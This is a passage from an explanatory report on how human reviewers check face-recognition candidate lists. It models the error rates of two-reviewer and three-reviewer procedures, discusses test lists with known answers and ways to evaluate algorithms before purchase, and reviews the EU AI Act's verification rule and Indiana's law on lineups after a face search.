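| Two reviewers, wrong choices spread evenly | 113 | 20 | 15% |
| Two reviewers, wrong choices all on the same lookalike | 113 | 156 | 58% |

The second reviewer helps a lot if errors are spread evenly across the candidates. If the errors fall on a single tempting lookalike, the agency loses half of its correct identifications, and those that remain are hardly more reliable than before. Real lists should fall somewhere between these two cases.

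Even the last row assumes that a mistake by one reviewer doesn't make a mistake by the other more likely. Suppose half of the match-absent lists contain a near-double who fools each reviewer 90% of the time, while the other half fool each reviewer only 10% of the time. Each reviewer still has a false alarm rate of 50%, but the two could agree on a stranger in 41% of match-absent lists, because both usually choose the near-double when there is one. That would be about 226 false alarms, compared with 275 for one reviewer alone. They would probably agree on more true matches as well, because some matches are easy for everyone.

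A second reviewer who sees only the pair the first reviewer chose, as in Michigan, can still reject the match. But the agency can no longer catch errors that would show up when two reviewers pick different wrong people from the list.

A World Economic Forum procedure, reproduced in a position paper by IDEMIA (2025), uses three experts. If the first finds a possible match, two others review it blind, and investigators receive the lead only if all three agree. If the experts performed at the rates estimated for the passport examiners and their errors were unrelated, all three would find the true match in about 30% of match-present lists and pick the same stranger in at most 2.4% of match-absent lists.

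The procedure is also meant to reduce misses. If the first review ends in "no recognition", another expert repeats the search from the beginning. The second expert may find a match that the first one missed, but may also choose a lookalike. On a match-absent list, the chance that at least one of two such examiners proposes somebody is about 50%, compared with 29% for one.

Some evidence from face lists suggests that several judgements are better than one. Balsdon and colleagues found that statistically combining students' ratings improved accuracy more than selecting students by their scores on screening tests. Combining ratings differs from requiring two people to agree, because a combined rating can keep a true match that one person doubted.

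### Test lists in daily work

Reviewers' errors usually go unnoticed because nobody knows the right answer. An agency can detect some of these errors by mixing lists with known answers into the ordinary queue. Airports already do something similar. White and colleagues describe software that projects a false image of a prohibited item, such as a knife, onto an X-ray operator's screen.

For a known match, the agency could use one photograph of an enrolled person as the probe and leave another in the gallery. For a known match-absent list, it could remove a person's photographs from a copy of the gallery, then search that copy for the person. Both kinds of list should look like ordinary work, with the same image quality and software settings.

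If each passport reviewer gets three test lists among 60 a day, and half of the test lists contain a match, each person will complete about 30 with a match and 30 without in 20 working days. That is enough to spot a very poor reviewer, but an estimated hit rate of 50% would have a margin of error of about 18 percentage points either way. A team of 24 would complete 720 of each kind, which cuts the margin for the whole team to about four points.

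Reviewing the test lists takes about 5% of the reviewers' time, and making them takes additional work. The agency must also remove any name chosen from a test list before an investigator acts on it.

The test can also change how reviewers perform. At the reported rate of passport fraud, the known matches would outnumber the real ones by about ten to one. Reviewers who see matches more often should miss fewer of them, but they may also become more willing to choose a stranger. The measured rates would apply to reviewers who receive test lists, so the agency would have to keep inserting those lists.

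Stewart and Kukucka suggest adding faces of people known to be innocent, such as people who died before the crime, to real lists. Police use fillers in lineups for the same reason, because choosing a filler is always a mistake. If one of eight faces is a known innocent, as convincing as the other lookalikes, and reviewers choose him from 3% of match-absent lists, their false alarm rate is probably about 24%. It is difficult to find dead people who resemble the probe that closely, and a filler who is easy to rule out would make reviewers look better than they are.

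### Testing software and reviewers before buying

An agency choosing between algorithms can run the same probes of enrolled and unenrolled people through each one, using its own gallery and the settings it plans to use. Its reviewers then judge the candidate lists without knowing which algorithm produced them. The agency should assign the lists to reviewers at random and never show a reviewer the same probe twice, because the reviewer might remember the earlier answer.

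The product with the best benchmark score may not be the best choice. In an invented example, product A lists the true match in 99% of searches for enrolled people, and reviewers find it on 50% of those lists. Product B lists the match in 97% of searches, but its lookalikes are easier to reject, so reviewers find the match on 55% of those lists. Overall, reviewers identify about 53% of enrolled people with product B and just under 50% with product A. The agency should also compare how often reviewers choose the wrong person with each product, using a realistic estimate of the share of people it searches for who are enrolled.

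Reviewers caught some products' errors more often than others', so Edakoth and colleagues recommend considering reviewers' performance when selecting an algorithm. Their test could serve as a quick first screen. It uses wrong matches picked at the same false match rates for every product, so products with incompatible score scales can be compared, and most volunteers finished their 12 pairs within ten minutes. An agency would need to use many more pairs for each product and then run a test with complete lists.

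These measures cost extra on top of the software. White and colleagues told Parliament that a system costs far more in total than it does to buy and install, and that budgets should cover regular tests, monitoring and staff selection.

### Rules that could reduce wrong selections

Professional guidance focuses on how reviewers compare faces and who may do the work. The Facial Identification Scientific Working Group defines the job of reviewing candidate lists and sets out procedures for it, but its guidelines are not law. SWGDE, a related group that covers digital evidence, refers readers to those documents. It describes a process in which software produces a small list of candidates and a trained person then looks for similarities and differences. Reviewers can easily overlook the differences when every candidate resembles the probe.

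Facial identification documents listed by NIST cover minimum training for users of face recognition systems, proficiency tests for different roles, and the features to compare in morphological analysis, a feature-by-feature comparison of faces. Edakoth and colleagues say that many organisations either use staff with no formal training in this method or don't give staff time for it. Following the guidance could therefore require shorter candidate lists or more staff.

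The Department of Justice advises US police to keep detailed logs of their searches, in addition to having the top candidates reviewed. An auditor needs the logs to find a wrong choice, though they would not prevent one.

The EU's AI Act goes further. Under the text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority must separately verify and confirm an identification from a remote biometric identification system before anyone acts on it. These systems identify people without their active involvement, for example by searching with security-camera stills.

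The rule does not apply to this class of system until 2 December 2027, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026. The National Law Review reports that an amendment published in July 2026 postponed the date from 2 August 2026.

The two-person requirement does not apply to systems used for law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum if it is disproportionate under EU or national law. A country can therefore exempt police searches, but they are not exempt automatically.

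The Act also does not clearly require blind review. An explanatory recital reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya allows both people to come from the same organisation and one of them to be the system's operator. "Separately" suggests two distinct judgements, but the text does not require the second reviewer to see the whole list or to be unaware of the first reviewer's choice. Michigan's peer review might have satisfied a rule like this, even though it failed to catch the error.

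### Rules that limit the consequences

Other rules are meant to prevent an arrest when a reviewer chooses the wrong person. The Department of Justice advises police to use the result of a face search as a lead, and never to rely on it alone to identify someone or establish probable cause.

Indiana has written part of this idea into law. The Indiana Code's *Use of facial recognition technology* (2025) forbids police to hold a lineup for a suspect identified through face recognition unless other evidence supports the belief that the suspect committed the crime. The law took effect on 1 July 2025, according to the Indiana Office of Court Services' *Eyewitness identification procedures* (2025), though Argueta and colleagues date it to 2026.

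The rule addresses a weakness in using a lineup to confirm a search result. The software and the reviewer have already picked someone who looks like the culprit, so a witness may choose that person for the same reason. The witness's choice then looks like independent evidence, although it mostly reflects the same resemblance. Argueta and colleagues think a law like this might have prevented many of the known wrongful arrests. They also note that the American Psychological Association recommends having evidence against a suspect before any lineup, and that no federal law covers the issue.

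Indiana's rule does not make reviewers more accurate. It also applies only to lineups and does not specify how much other evidence police need, so a weak tip might be enough in practice. Under another section of the Indiana Code, a defendant can use a police breach of the lineup rules to support a claim of mistaken identification, provided the evidence is otherwise admissible.

The same legislation requires police conducting a lineup to tell witnesses that the suspect may not be present and to record how confident witnesses are in any choice, according to the Innocence Project's *Indiana Passes First Eyewitness Identification Reform Bill*. The committee version of the bill, the Indiana General Assembly's *Senate Bill No. 141* (2025), also required a recent photograph of the suspect and an officer running the lineup who did not know which person was the suspect. A recent photograph might have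 helped Porcha Woodruff, whom the victim picked from an old driving licence picture although a newer one existed.
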